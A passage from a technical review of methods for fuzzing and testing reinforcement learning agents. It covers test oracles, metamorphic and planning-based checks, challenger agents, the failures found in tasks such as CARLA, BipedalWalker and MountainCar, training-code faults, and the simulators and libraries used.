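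On the second level, even the safest agent failed nearly every time at several boundary states. The agents matched the fuzz traces only near the end, after following the traces past most of the danger. The search took minutes and the fuzzing took a few hours on a laptop, while training took several days on a cluster.

### Access to the agent and simulator

Searching over trajectories usually takes more access than MDPFuzz needs:

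| Method | Information needed | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | States and total reward | Set the start |
| STARLA | Training episodes, Q-values, action probabilities | Resume from a recorded state, replace observations |
| Boundary states and fuzz traces | States, rewards, success or failure | Choose actions, return to earlier states |
| DreamTest | Step-by-step training log | Set the start |

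Zolfagharian and colleagues describe STARLA as "data-box" testing, meaning that it needs the training data but not the agent's internals. In practice it also needs the network's Q-values for every state, which a supplier may not provide. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) requires a complete model of the environment, which few realistic simulators include. It uses the model to find the states where a decision matters most for safety and to prove that, under the model, the policy is safe when it starts from some of them.

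### Replay when transitions are random

Random transitions make all these searches harder, because repeating the same actions may not lead to the same states. If each step has a 99% chance of turning out as recorded, a 200-step episode has a 13% chance of repeating exactly.

Tappler and colleagues deal with this during the search by trying each action several times. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, they need

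n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

tries. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this comes to 22, and for p = 0.01 it rises to 230. The confidence applies to one outcome of one action, not to the whole search. The chance of seeing ten such outcomes, each with 90% confidence, is only about 35% if they are independent. The tester also has to guess p, which is rarely known for a black-box simulator.

They run each test case ten times and report how often it fails. Ten passes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. In one experiment, a small set of tests found failures at a boundary state, but a larger set that included the same tests found none there.

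States close to the edge of failure are especially unstable. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) searches for pairs of nearly identical states where a driving model handles one but fails from the other. It reruns each pair three times when it finds it and ten more times at the end, then records how often the difference reappears.

A tester can instead remove the randomness. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each test case consists of a state and a random seed that fixes every chance event in the simulator, and the agent always takes its most likely action. This makes replays exact, but each test covers only one sequence of chance events, so a tester who wants to know how often a state leads to failure still has to try many seeds.

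## When is a failure the agent's fault?

Fixing every chance event makes a failure repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have avoided it. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* gives the test oracle its usual form, a rule TC that turns a trajectory τ into a verdict:

TC(τ) = 1 if the trajectory meets the failure criterion, and 0 otherwise

The verdict depends only on the outcome. Two cars that hit the same wall get the same verdict, even if one had 50 metres to brake and the other started half a metre away at full speed.

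Software testers face the oracle problem when they don't know a program's correct output. For an agent, the unknown is how well the best possible policy would have done from the same start. A tester who doesn't know this may blame the agent for a failure that no policy could have avoided, or pass an agent that completed an easy task badly.

### Forbidden states, reward thresholds and time limits

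Most fuzzers use one of these simple rules or a combination of them:

| Oracle | Counts as a failure | Unfair to the agent when | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | A collision or fall | No policy could have escaped | Safe but poor behaviour |
| Reward threshold | A total reward below a set value | The start is hard | Faults that the reward doesn't penalise |
| Time limit | A goal not reached in n steps | The route is too long or blocked | Slow or risky episodes that finish in time |

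Testers can disagree about whether the same episode is a failure. In CartPole, *Learning from the Test* counts a failure if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. STARLA's oracle did not check the pole, so it would not count a pole toppling in the middle of the track as a failure.

A reward threshold can cause a slow success to be counted as a safety failure. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height and loses a point per step. *Learning from the Test* counts any total below −100 as a failure, so an agent that reaches the target after 110 steps fails even though it completed the task. Two hours of fuzzing found an average of 1,184 failures in Acrobot and 77 in CartPole. The paper lists both as safety failures, although reaching the target late in Acrobot is not catastrophic.

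Time limits can also produce odd results. Kang and colleagues count a crash in BipedalWalker if the robot falls within 300 steps, so a robot that stands still for all 300 steps passes. In CARLA, they count a failure if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps, so a careful driver who waits behind a queue can fail without endangering anyone.

### Avoidable failures

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, define a bug as a failure that the agent could have avoided. A state s is a bug in policy π if

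P(π, s) > P*(s)

where P(π, s) is the probability that the agent fails from s, and P*(s) is the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If even the best driver would crash on 5% of runs from an icy start, an agent that crashes on 5% has no bug there, while one that crashes on 8% does. The comparison resembles the shortfall g from the discussion of hard starts, with failures in place of reward.

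A tester can estimate P(π, s) by running the agent many times, but P*(s) requires the best possible policy, which developers who train an agent usually can't calculate.

Eniser and colleagues also use a definition that is quicker to check, which fixes the random seed. The agent has a bug if it fails but another policy would have succeeded with the same chance events. Bad luck can therefore count as a bug. Suppose a hidden car comes from the left on 10% of runs and from the right on 90%, and the agent steers left. When the car comes from the left, the crash counts as a bug because steering right would have avoided it, even though steering left was the better choice given the odds.

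Unavoidable failures can be common. Eniser and colleagues trained a LunarLander agent that scored well, averaging 175 out of a possible 200 points under their scoring. They then searched for ways to avoid crashing from the test states where the agent had failed, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. The share is probably high because they reached new test states by playing up to 25 actions at a time, some of them random, which could make a crash unavoidable before the agent took over. A fuzzer that changes only ordinary starting states may produce fewer unavoidable crashes, but its raw crash count still doesn't equal the number of bugs.

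### Easier versions of the same task

Metamorphic testing compares a program's results on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. Eniser and colleagues apply it to agents on the principle that if an agent solves a problem, it should also solve an easier version.

One test task, Highway, has a fast left lane and a slow right lane. The other cars keep to their lanes and drive at constant speeds. Suppose the agent starts in the right lane behind a slow car, while a fast car approaches from behind in the left lane. The agent brakes, lets the fast car pass and reaches the end of the road. The tester then removes the slow car and runs the agent again. This time the agent speeds up, moves left and hits the fast car.

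The second failure is a bug. The actions that worked with the slow car present would also work without it, because the remaining traffic drives exactly as before. The tester has therefore shown that a safe policy exists for the easier start, without working out the best way to drive.

The same argument works with probabilities. Let s be the original start and t the easier one:

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t)

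The first inequality holds because t is easier than s, and the second because no policy does better than the best one. The tester observes the third. Together they imply that the agent fails from t more often than necessary. If it crashes on 20% of runs from s and 40% from t, the best policy would crash on at most 20% of runs from t, so at least half of the agent's crashes from t are avoidable.

The proof is weaker when failure probabilities are estimated from repeated runs. Eniser and colleagues ran the agent 50 times from each state, so an estimate of 20% can easily be off by five percentage points. They also compared each test state with up to 500 harder versions and reported a bug as soon as one had a lower measured failure rate. Where some risk is unavoidable, one of those harder versions could have a lower measured rate by chance, so even a flawless agent could be reported as having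 a bug. They leave proper statistical bounds to future work.

Highway is simple enough for an exact calculation of which test states are bugs, so they could check the method against a perfect oracle:

| Average number of bugs found | Perfect oracle | Metamorphic oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Over many random seeds | 588.7 | 553.2 |
| Under one random seed per state | 79.8 | 71.2 |

The metamorphic oracle found about nine in ten bugs under a single random seed and a slightly higher share over many. It matters more to a tester that a single replay would have missed most of the bug states, because the agent happened to survive from them under the one seed chosen.

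Eniser and colleagues also tried the rule that an agent's next action shouldn't change when the tester makes the road easier, which is similar to rules used in earlier tests of driving networks. With it they found 40.3 true bugs, compared with 71.2 with the metamorphic oracle under the same random seeds. The rule also produces false alarms, because an agent can safely choose a different action on a clearer road. Comparing how whole episodes end avoids these false alarms.

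The method is inconclusive if the agent fails both versions. It works best with small changes, because an agent that crashes on a quiet road will probably also crash on a much busier one.

### When "easier" is hard to establish

Removing a car makes Highway easier because the other drivers don't react. In CARLA, other drivers do react, so removing a car might let the one behind it reach a junction earlier and block the agent's path, and the original actions might no longer work. Eniser and colleagues treat smoother ground as easier for BipedalWalker, which is plausible but relies on a judgement about walking rather than a proof.

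MountainCar has no obstacle that the tester could remove to make the task easier. Moving the car closer to the flag does not always help either, because the car has to build up speed by rocking, and a start high on the left-hand slope can be better than one on the valley floor. The tester could instead extend the time limit from 200 steps to 300, which cannot make the task harder. But the hand-written rule from the worked example would stay stuck at −0.524 under both limits, so the oracle would find nothing.

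Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, extend the principle to rewards, so an agent's expected reward should be at least as high from the easier state as from the harder one. They run the agent N times from each state and report a bug if it earns less from the easier state in every pair of runs. If the two states were equally good, the probability of this happening by chance would be at most 1 in 2ᴺ, or about 0.1% for N = 10. But an agent can earn less from a state that is easier to survive. In the standard LunarLander, every frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3 points, so lowering the ground might reduce even a perfect agent's score by lengthening the descent.

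### Oracles from automated planning

In classical planning, a written model lists every variable, action and cost, and nothing happens by chance, so a program can prove that one state is easier than another. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) does this for agents that should reach a goal at the lowest cost. A state is a bug if the agent's plan from that state costs more than the lowest-cost plan, or if the agent finds no plan although one exists.

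Deciding for every state whether the agent is at fault is as hard as finding the best plan, so practical oracles prove only some of the bugs. One oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions, lets the agent finish from there, and reports a bug if any resulting plan is better than the agent's own. Another applies to tasks where the agent can undo every action. There, every state is solvable because the agent could return to the start, so any failure to reach the goal is a bug.

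Eisenhut and colleagues add an oracle that works out by how much two states can differ. If h*(s) is the cost of the cheapest plan from s, the program calculates a number D with

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

and reports a bug at t if the agent's costs c satisfy

c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t)

Suppose an obstacle can add at most two steps to a route. Let s be the state without it and t the state with it, so D(s, t) = −2. If the agent takes 10 steps without the obstacle and 15 with it, the difference is −5, which is less than −2. The shortest route with the obstacle takes at most 12 steps, so the agent took at least three unnecessary steps. The original metamorphic oracle can't detect this failure, because an agent is expected to do worse on the harder task.

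In the experiments, the new oracles found bugs much faster than searching for better plans did, and combining the two almost always worked best. But the calculation needs the written model, which driving simulators don't usually include.

### How few decisions must change?

All these oracles identify states from which the agent could have done better, but they don't show where it went wrong. A car that accelerates into a wall may have turned the last corner 27 steps earlier. If the crash was avoidable from the corner, every state on the way to the wall is a bug state, even though the agent may have made only one bad decision.

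Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, look for that decision. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from it whatever chance events follow. A fault is an action that the agent takes in a safe state and that can lead to an unsafe one. They find it as follows:

1. A fuzzer looks for a run that ends in failure. Where an action has several possible outcomes, it favours those that seem closest to failure.
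2. A search program starts at the end of the run and works backwards, checking whether each state is safe.
3. Where an action can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one, the program reports a fault.

Another question is how far a safe policy must differ from the agent's. A state is r-safe if some policy avoids failure from there while departing from the agent's choices at most r times on any run. A small r means the developer may need to change very little of the agent's policy.

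The hand-written MountainCar rule illustrates both ideas, if missing the flag by step 200 counts as the failure. When the car starts at −0.524, the rule never turns on the engine. Forcing the car to accelerate on the first step gives it a speed of about 0.001, ten times the cut-off, and the rule then drives it to the flag in about 120 steps. The start is 1-safe because changing one decision prevents the failure.

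The fault, however, comes much later. The car could wait at the bottom for dozens of steps and still reach the flag in time, so the action that makes failure unavoidable comes around step 80. The agent leaves the engine off for the same reason at step 80 as at step 1. Fault analysis finds when failure becomes unavoidable, which may be later than when the mistake began.

Jain and colleagues tested neural policies on puzzles, deliveries and control tasks such as CartPole. Their most effective program found at least one fault in 86% of failed runs, and nearly always exactly one. In the other runs, the starting state was already unsafe or the program couldn't reach an answer within its limits. For a considerable share of bug states, one change per run wasn't enough. If the agent needs to act differently each time it returns to the same situation, every repetition counts as another change, so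 it's possible that no finite number of changes r is enough.

Under their definition of safety, a state is unsafe if the unluckiest sequence of events would force a failure, however improbable that sequence is. A policy can count as safe without ever reaching the goal. For example, a delivery truck that stays parked could be considered safe. The analysis can therefore identify a decision that led to a collision without offering an alternative that a developer would want.

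### A second policy as a check

In a simulator without a written model, a tester can run another agent from the same starting state to check whether the task is solvable from there. Kang and colleagues do this with a separately trained validation policy for each task. They count a crash only if the validation policy completes the task from the same starting state.

| Task | Validation policy | Failure rate of validation policy | Failure rate of agent under test |
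|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | PPO | 0% | 1.1% |
| BipedalWalker | SAC | 0% | 1.6% |
| CARLA | CaRL | 2.5% | 7.2% |

These rates come from random starts. PPO and SAC are training algorithms. CaRL is a driving agent, the most robust one available to Kang and colleagues for CARLA.

In a deterministic simulator, every counted crash is avoidable, because the validation policy avoided it. But the check also discards every start from which both policies fail, and some of those are solvable. For example, if the validation policy for MountainCar had the same cut-off as the hand-written rule, it would also get stuck at −0.524, and the tester would dismiss the bug as an impossible start.

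The failure rates allow a rough estimate of the share of the agent's crashes that the check could omit in CARLA. If the two policies failed independently, the check would omit 2.5% of them. If the agent also failed from every start where CaRL fails, the share would be 2.5 / 7.2, or about 35%. The true share is probably between these, because heavy traffic is difficult for both policies. A fuzzer that seeks out hard starts could raise it.

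CARLA's random traffic also weakens the evidence from the crashes that count as the agent's fault. A single success by the validation policy shows that success was possible, but that policy may have met easier traffic than the agent did. To show that the agent took more risk than necessary, the tester would need to run both policies several times or give them the same random events.

### DELTA and the challenger agent

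A good validation policy may not exist, and training one from scratch can take as long as training the agent under test. DELTA, the method in *Learning from the Test*, avoids this delay by training its second agent, the challenger, on the records from safety testing. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from stored states, actions and rewards.

The method also extends testing to episodes that don't crash. From a given start, the agent has an optimality issue if

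R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ

where R is the total reward and δ a margin that the tester chooses. In a deterministic simulator, a higher-scoring episode proves that the agent's policy wasn't optimal from that start. The challenger needn't be better overall, because one start is enough to reveal a weakness.

The researchers tested DELTA on CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. They fuzzed each agent for two hours with CureFuzz, and repeated this five times to collect five sets of records. From each set they trained challengers with three algorithms:

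- Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the actions in the records.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) looks for the most rewarding action among those similar to the recorded ones.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its reward estimates for actions that are rare in the records.

Another two hours of fuzzing with each challenger gave these average numbers of issues:

| Task | BC | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
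| CartPole | 79 | 106 | 84 |
| MountainCar | 1,243 | 3,752 | 2,144 |
| Acrobot | 2,900 | 5,450 | 4,811 |
| Hopper | 1,232 | 1,739 | 875 |
| Walker2D | 1,251 | 1,543 | 779 |
| Average | 1,341 | 2,518 | 1,739 |

BCQ found the most issues on every task, although it didn't always produce the highest-scoring challenger. In MountainCar, BCQ exposed far more issues than CQL, even though its challengers scored lower on average (−128.2, compared with −126.6 for CQL).

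A large number of issues doesn't mean that the agent is poor, as the results for BC show. A perfect copy of the agent would earn the same reward from every start and expose no issues, so the 1,341 issues must come from imperfect copies whose errors happened to help. Each issue still proves that a better episode was possible, but two equally good agents with slightly different policies would also each earn more reward than the other from many starts.

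The researchers then compared DELTA with MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and GMT, and gave all four methods the same BCQ challengers. On average, DELTA found 50.2% more issues than the best of the other three on each task. Since the oracle was the same, the advantage came from how DELTA chose its starts. Without its preference for seeds from which the challenger already leads, DELTA found 2,238 issues in Acrobot instead of 5,450. The comparison didn't include random testing.

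### Margins and rewards

All the experiments set δ to zero, so any improvement counted, even reaching the flag one step sooner in MountainCar. The agent averaged −129.8 in that environment, only 1.6 points behind the BCQ challengers. The researchers grouped the agent's trajectories from the thousands of MountainCar starting states where they found issues, and saw only three or four patterns of behaviour.

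The hand-written rule would similarly produce many minor issues. From −0.526, a challenger without the cut-off would reach the flag five or six steps sooner. DELTA would report that start as well as −0.524, from which the car never reaches the flag. CartPole counts are more meaningful because all complete episodes score the same, so a challenger can win only if the agent fails before the end.

A larger margin would remove the trivial cases, but its size has to suit the task. A margin of ten points equals ten steps in MountainCar but only 0.3% of the Hopper agent's average reward.

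The oracle's verdicts also depend on how well the reward is designed. If the reward favours running stop signs, as in the earlier example, DELTA will report a lawful driver as suboptimal whenever the challenger earns more reward by running one. *Learning from the Test* treats reward design as a separate problem and suggests that developers add any further requirement to the reward before testing.

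A challenger that finds nothing provides weaker evidence. The paper describes this outcome as confirmation that the agent performs well, but acknowledges that the challenger may be poorly trained in regions the safety tests barely explored. The challenger learns only from the agent's own episodes, so it may have no example of a better approach. The number of weaknesses it finds is therefore a lower bound on the agent's actual number.

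### Chance in the comparison

DELTA's basic rule assumes that neither the agent nor the environment behaves randomly, because otherwise the challenger could win by luck. For random environments, the researchers run both agents five times from each start and report an issue only if a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test gives a p-value below 0.05.

They tried this on a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind. DELTA with the BCQ challenger found an average of 88 issues, compared with 32 for CureFuzz, the next best method. DELTA had found 1,739 in Hopper without wind. The number fell partly because each start now takes ten episodes instead of two, and partly because the test leaves out many small differences that the zero margin would have counted.

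Some of the 88 may still be due to chance. With five runs each and no ties, two equally good agents have a 4.8% chance of passing the test at any given start. If the fuzzer tried 1,000 such starts, it would report about 48 false issues, and the published rule doesn't correct for the number of starts tested. A tester could rerun each reported start with new random seeds and keep only those where the challenger wins again.

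## What failures does fuzzing reveal?

Fuzzers mostly report collisions and falls, because those are the failures that most oracles check for. Pang and colleagues, who presented MDPFuzz at a conference in 2022, published these counts from twelve-hour runs on five agents:

| Agent | Steps per episode | Mutated starts | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,587 | 164 | 4.6% |
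| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,160 | 89 | 2.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,695 | 129 | 1.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,628 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 100 | 530,805 | 80 | 0.02% |

Because the fuzzer was steering towards failure, the shares aren't ordinary failure rates. He and colleagues later ran MDPFuzz on the same agents and got similar counts.

The count for Cooperative Navigation is the least certain. When Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues replicated MDPFuzz, they found two serious bugs in the released code for that task. One filled the seed pool with the final states of episodes instead of their starting states, so many of the mutated episodes were probably very short. In BipedalWalker, about one mutation in five left the seed unchanged. Pang and colleagues told the replication team that they had edited the code after the experiments, so the bugs may not have affected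 the published counts.

### Collisions

In one CARLA crash, the car starts at rest and isn't touching anything. The agent accelerates without adjusting the steering and hits a fence five seconds later. Pang and colleagues point out that it could have turned left or reversed.

Many of the ACAS Xu collisions began with the two aircraft on courses that would meet unless one turned. Such a start is not necessarily an unfair test, because the system is meant to avoid collisions by turning. In Cooperative Navigation, the agents collided with each other, and these crashes are hard to attribute to one policy because each agent's best move depends on what the others do.

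### Falls

Kang and colleagues studied how the robot in BipedalWalker falls. They recorded the trajectories that ended in a crash, compressed each one into a few numbers and clustered similar ones. For two falls from each of two clusters, they drew heatmaps showing how much each input contributed to the robot's decisions at each step.

In the first cluster, the robot was moving slowly, lost stable support and fell forward. In the second, it became unstable towards the rear, failed to regain its support and fell backward. Kang and colleagues conclude that different clusters correspond to different root causes. Four falls are weak evidence for this, and the falls found by random testing alone formed about 16 clusters on average. The heatmaps show which readings influenced the robot, but not why it learned the wrong response during training.

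A robot can also fall after a very small change to its starting state. Lin and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid by changing each of 47 starting positions and velocities by up to 0.01. It fell within 1,000 steps in 112 of 100,000 random tests.

### Missed goals, invalid actions and wasted steps

An agent can fail without hitting anything or falling over. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) describes a parking task in which the car can fail by running out of time before it is in the target space at the right angle, or by hitting a car parked next to the space. An oracle that checked only whether the agent had parked would count these as the same failure, although the second is much more serious.

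Gross and colleagues tested an agent that plays second in Connect Four, varying only the column of the opponent's first coin. The agent won from four of the seven columns and lost from the other three. Mathematicians have solved this game, and the second player can always force at least a draw unless the first coin goes in the middle column. None of the three losses followed a middle opening, so all of them were avoidable. The agent did win when the first coin went in the middle, but only because the opponent made a mistake.

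In Taxi, an agent can take an invalid action, such as dropping off a passenger who is not aboard. The simulator subtracts ten points and leaves the state unchanged, so a policy that always takes the same action in the same state repeats the mistake until the time limit. By contrast, the driving agent in CARLA usually recovered from a bad steering decision because the car had moved to a new state.

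An agent can also succeed inefficiently. *Learning from the Test* reports thousands of starting states from which a second agent earned more reward than the first.

### Where failures occur

When a test case has only two numbers, a tester can plot every failure on a map. Gross and colleagues did this for a publicly available LunarLander policy. They kept the landscape fixed and varied the initial horizontal and vertical forces on the craft, each between −1000 and 1000. Whole numbers alone give about 4 million combinations.

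The policy landed safely from most of the starts tested. In random testing, it was least safe when the force pushed the craft down and to the right. An evolutionary search and a simplified version of MDPFuzz each found particular clusters of failures, so the results differed between the three methods. The policy also fired its left engine more often in the two guided searches and its main engine more often in random testing. A developer who saw the results of only one method could easily misjudge where the policy is weak.

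Lin and colleagues tested a different policy with forces of up to 1,500 in each direction and found failures in the same corner. The policy failed from 164 of 100,000 random starts, or 0.16%. If those failures filled a single square on the map, the square would be about 120 units wide on a map 3,000 units wide.

The landing pad is in the middle, so a push to the left should be about as hard to correct as a push to the right. The one-sided pattern suggests a weakness in the policy, although uneven ground could also contribute. A tester could separate the two causes by running the same policy on a mirrored landscape.

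Lin and colleagues also compared agents trained with three algorithms on each of CartPole, LunarLander and MountainCar. Some failures formed solid blocks in similar places for every algorithm. This suggests that these failures depend mainly on the task, so changing the training algorithm may do little to reduce them. Other failures were isolated points, which a search that concentrates on the blocks can miss.

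Failures weren't always clustered where researchers expected. In MountainCar, Lin and colleagues predicted that a car at rest near the valley floor, around position −0.52, would have the most trouble, but their main test agent's failures were concentrated near −0.3.

### Do crashes look different inside the network?

Pang and colleagues also compared which neurons in the agents' networks were active in three groups of episodes: those that ended in a crash, ordinary ones, and ones from randomly mutated starts. They plotted the activity using t-SNE, a technique that turns long lists of numbers into points on a flat map, generally keeping similar lists close together. For all five agents, the crash episodes were clearly separate from the others, while the episodes from mutated starts mostly mixed with the ordinary ones.

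The MDPFuzz paper concludes that its fuzzer reaches unusual parts of a network's internal logic that random mutation rarely reaches, even though the starting states looked normal and had passed the simulators' checks.

A simpler explanation is that the maps include states from the whole episode, not just the start. A car pressed against a fence or a robot about to hit the ground gives unusual readings, which usually activate a network differently whatever caused the crash. Comparing only the starting states, or states long before the crash, would be a better test. t-SNE can also make groups look more separate than they are.

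The researchers also built a detector that measures how far a new activation pattern lies from the normal ones. They used 6,000 patterns, half from crashes, and held back 20% for testing. For every agent, the detector had at least a 78% chance of rating a random crash pattern as more abnormal than a random normal one. This figure may be too high, because the 3,000 crash patterns came from at most 598 reported crashes. Many must have come from the same episodes, so a random split could put nearly identical patterns in both the training and test data.

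The replication by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues covered MDPFuzz's ability to find failures, not the activation analysis. In a related analysis of a taxi policy, *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared states that an explanation method had marked as critical with the remaining states, and found that the groups of neurons involved overlapped by about 93%. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because a critical state isn't the same as a crash, but it doesn't support the idea that difficult moments use a separate part of the network.

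Kang and colleagues showed that a classifier can recognise most approaching crashes from only the observations and actions of the last 25 steps, without looking inside the network. This result fits the simpler explanation.

### What causes a crash?

A crash shows that something went wrong, but the same crash can have very different causes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists twelve places to look, including the reward, the observations, the simulator and the way the agent explored during training. Pang and colleagues don't establish why their car drove into the fence. Here are four possible explanations and a way to check each:

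| Possible cause | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The car rarely started facing a fence in training | Train a copy from such starts and test it on new ones |
| Incomplete reward | Waiting or reversing cost more than a collision | Compare the total reward for escaping and for crashing |
| Limited observation | The camera didn't show the fence clearly | Give another agent the exact positions of obstacles |
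| Error in the training code | The program recorded collisions incorrectly | Inspect the training records, then correct and retrain |

Several results suggest that the agents generalise poorly. In the standard version of CartPole, the cart starts within 0.05 units of the centre. Lin and colleagues tested starts up to 0.9 units away and found failures at one side of that range. Their MountainCar failures near −0.3 were also outside the usual starting range of −0.6 to −0.4. The late-level failures in Super Mario Bros. are also consistent with poor generalisation.

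Some failures don't come from unfamiliar starts. Gross and colleagues found more than 100 cases in CartPole where an agent kept the pole balanced from one start but failed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright. Even after training, a policy can fail in situations that lie between ones it handles well.

### Bugs in the training set-up

A weakness in a policy may come from a mistake that a developer made before training began. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *μPRL*, collected such mistakes from 2,787 posts on the programming sites GitHub and Stack Exchange. They concentrated on developers who use established libraries, since people who write an algorithm from scratch make other kinds of error. Two researchers labelled each post and then met to settle their disagreements. They ended up with 48 types of fault in eight categories:

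| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward function | The reward doesn't cover everything the agent might do |
| Training process | Every episode starts from the same state |
| Inference | An agent that learned to choose actions at random must always take the most likely one |
| Environment set-up | The program marks the end of an episode incorrectly |
| Replay buffer | The store of past experience is too small |
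| Network update | The agent updates its reward estimates too often or too rarely |
| Exploration | The agent never tries unfamiliar actions |
| Regularisation | A setting that encourages varied actions has a poor value |

Some of these are coding errors, but many are poor choices of settings. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), an earlier study that Thomas and colleagues built on, describes a deep Q-network for CartPole that never explored. The program ran without an error message, but the agent got stuck at a mediocre reward.

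A wrongly marked ending shows how a small bug can distort what an agent learns. A deep Q-network learns to predict future reward from the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. If the episode has really ended, there is no future reward and the target is just r. Suppose a MountainCar episode reaches its time limit with the car still in the valley, and the network expects another −60 points from there. With r = −1 and γ = 0.99, the target should be −1 + 0.99 × (−60) = −60.4. If the program treats the time limit as a true ending, the target is −1. The agent then learns that being stuck in the valley costs almost nothing.

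A fuzzer might later find that this agent fails to reach the flag from certain starts, but those episodes would not identify the bug. Thomas and colleagues used such failures to measure how good a set of tests is. They added faults to the training set-up, trained ten normal and ten faulty agents, and ran matching pairs through the tests. A pair counted as a detection if the faulty agent failed significantly more often, and the tests had to detect the fault in at least half of the pairs.

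When failures are rare, it takes many episodes to tell a faulty agent from a normal one, and a single crash is almost no evidence of a bug in the training code. If the normal agent fails from 2 of 200 starts, the faulty one must fail from at least 10 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Retraining with new random seeds doesn't establish whether a bug in the code caused a failure. Recurring failures might suggest a bug, since it would affect every new agent, but they may also reflect a difficult task. Lin and colleagues found similar blocks of failures under different algorithms, and the task's difficulty was the likely reason. Inference faults are easier to check because the tester can keep the same policy, switch between random and most-likely actions, and rerun the same starts.

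### Faults in deployed agents

An agent controlling a real machine can also fail because the machine doesn't do what the policy tells it to. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines the problem of finding such faults from the policy, a simulator and a series of observed states. A program calculates how well the observed states fit what the policy and simulator would have produced, and looks for a faulty action if the fit is too poor.

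Suppose a MountainCar policy accelerates to the right when the car is at position −0.5 with a velocity of 0.01. The velocity should become about 0.0108. If the next observed velocity is 0.0088 instead, the engine must have pushed left, because the equations give that value for the opposite action. The policy's decision was reasonable, but the car did not carry it out.

Diagnosis is harder when observations are missing. With three actions available at each step, there are 243 possible action sequences between two observations five steps apart, and several may be consistent with both. Intermittent faults and stochastic policies or environments also make diagnosis harder.

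Natan and colleagues provide faulty runs from seven standard tasks, including MountainCar, Taxi and Pong, so that researchers can compare diagnosis methods. They created the faults by replacing some of the actions the policy chose. They don't propose a diagnosis method, so the paper doesn't show how accurate one would be.

Any such method also needs an accurate simulator. If a real car brakes more slowly on a wet road than the simulator predicts, the program could report a brake fault when the error is in the simulator.

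## Which simulators and libraries are used, and how do they affect the results?

An inaccurate simulator can make a sound policy look faulty, and so can an error in the code that connects the two. A typical test runs on several pieces of software, each with a separate job:

| Software | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Gym | The original interface and a set of simulated tasks | Unmaintained since 2022 |
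| Gymnasium | An updated version of both | Version 1.3.0, April 2026 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | Training algorithms such as PPO, SAC and DQN | Version 2.9.0, June 2026 |
| RL Baselines3 Zoo | Training scripts, tuned settings and trained agents | Version 2.9.1, June 2026 |
| Box2D, MuJoCo, CARLA | The physics | Separate projects |

The interface has two main functions. The reset function starts a new episode and returns the first observation. The step function takes an action, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the next observation and the reward. Most of the smaller tasks share this interface, so a fuzzer written for one needs few changes to work with another. CARLA has its own interface, so testers have to write an adapter for it.

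OpenAI put few resources into Gym after its release, according to the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Gymnasium. Gym's developers now ask users on its website to switch to Gymnasium, which is still changing, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) show. Stable-Baselines3 is more settled. Its developers plan no major changes and mostly fix bugs, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' software directory entry, *stable-baselines3*. They still publish releases, and Stable Baselines3's *Changelog* (2026) and RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Changelog* (2026) both list one on 15 June 2026.

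The Zoo affects results because many researchers test the agents it supplies. Mazouni and Gotlieb took their LunarLander and BipedalWalker agents from it, Gross and colleagues used its LunarLander agent, and Kang and colleagues used its BipedalWalker agent. When several studies report similar results for BipedalWalker, they may have tested the same downloaded policy.

### The main test environments

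The table lists common set-ups. The third column shows how many numbers describe a test case, though a fuzzer may mutate only some of them.

| Task | What testers mutate | Numbers | Step limit | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Starting position | 2 | 200 | Flag not reached |
| CartPole | Position and speed of the cart and pole | 4 | 200 or 400 | Cart or pole past a set limit |
| LunarLander | Initial force on the craft | 2 | 1,000 | Craft hits the ground or leaves the screen |
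| BipedalWalker | Types of ground | 15 | 300 | Fall |
| Taxi | Taxi, passenger and destination | 4 | 200 | Invalid action or collision |
| Hopper | Joint positions and speeds | 12 | 1,000 | Fall |
| Walker2D | Joint positions and speeds | 18 | 1,000 | Fall |
| Cooperative Navigation | Starting positions | 12 | 100 | Collision between agents |
| ACAS Xu | Positions and speeds of two aircraft | 4 | 100 | Collision |
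| CARLA | Vehicles, sometimes also route and weather | 66 or 406 | 100 or 200 | Collision, sometimes also a missed destination |

The entries for Hopper and Walker2D are the standard settings of those tasks, and a particular study may mutate fewer values.

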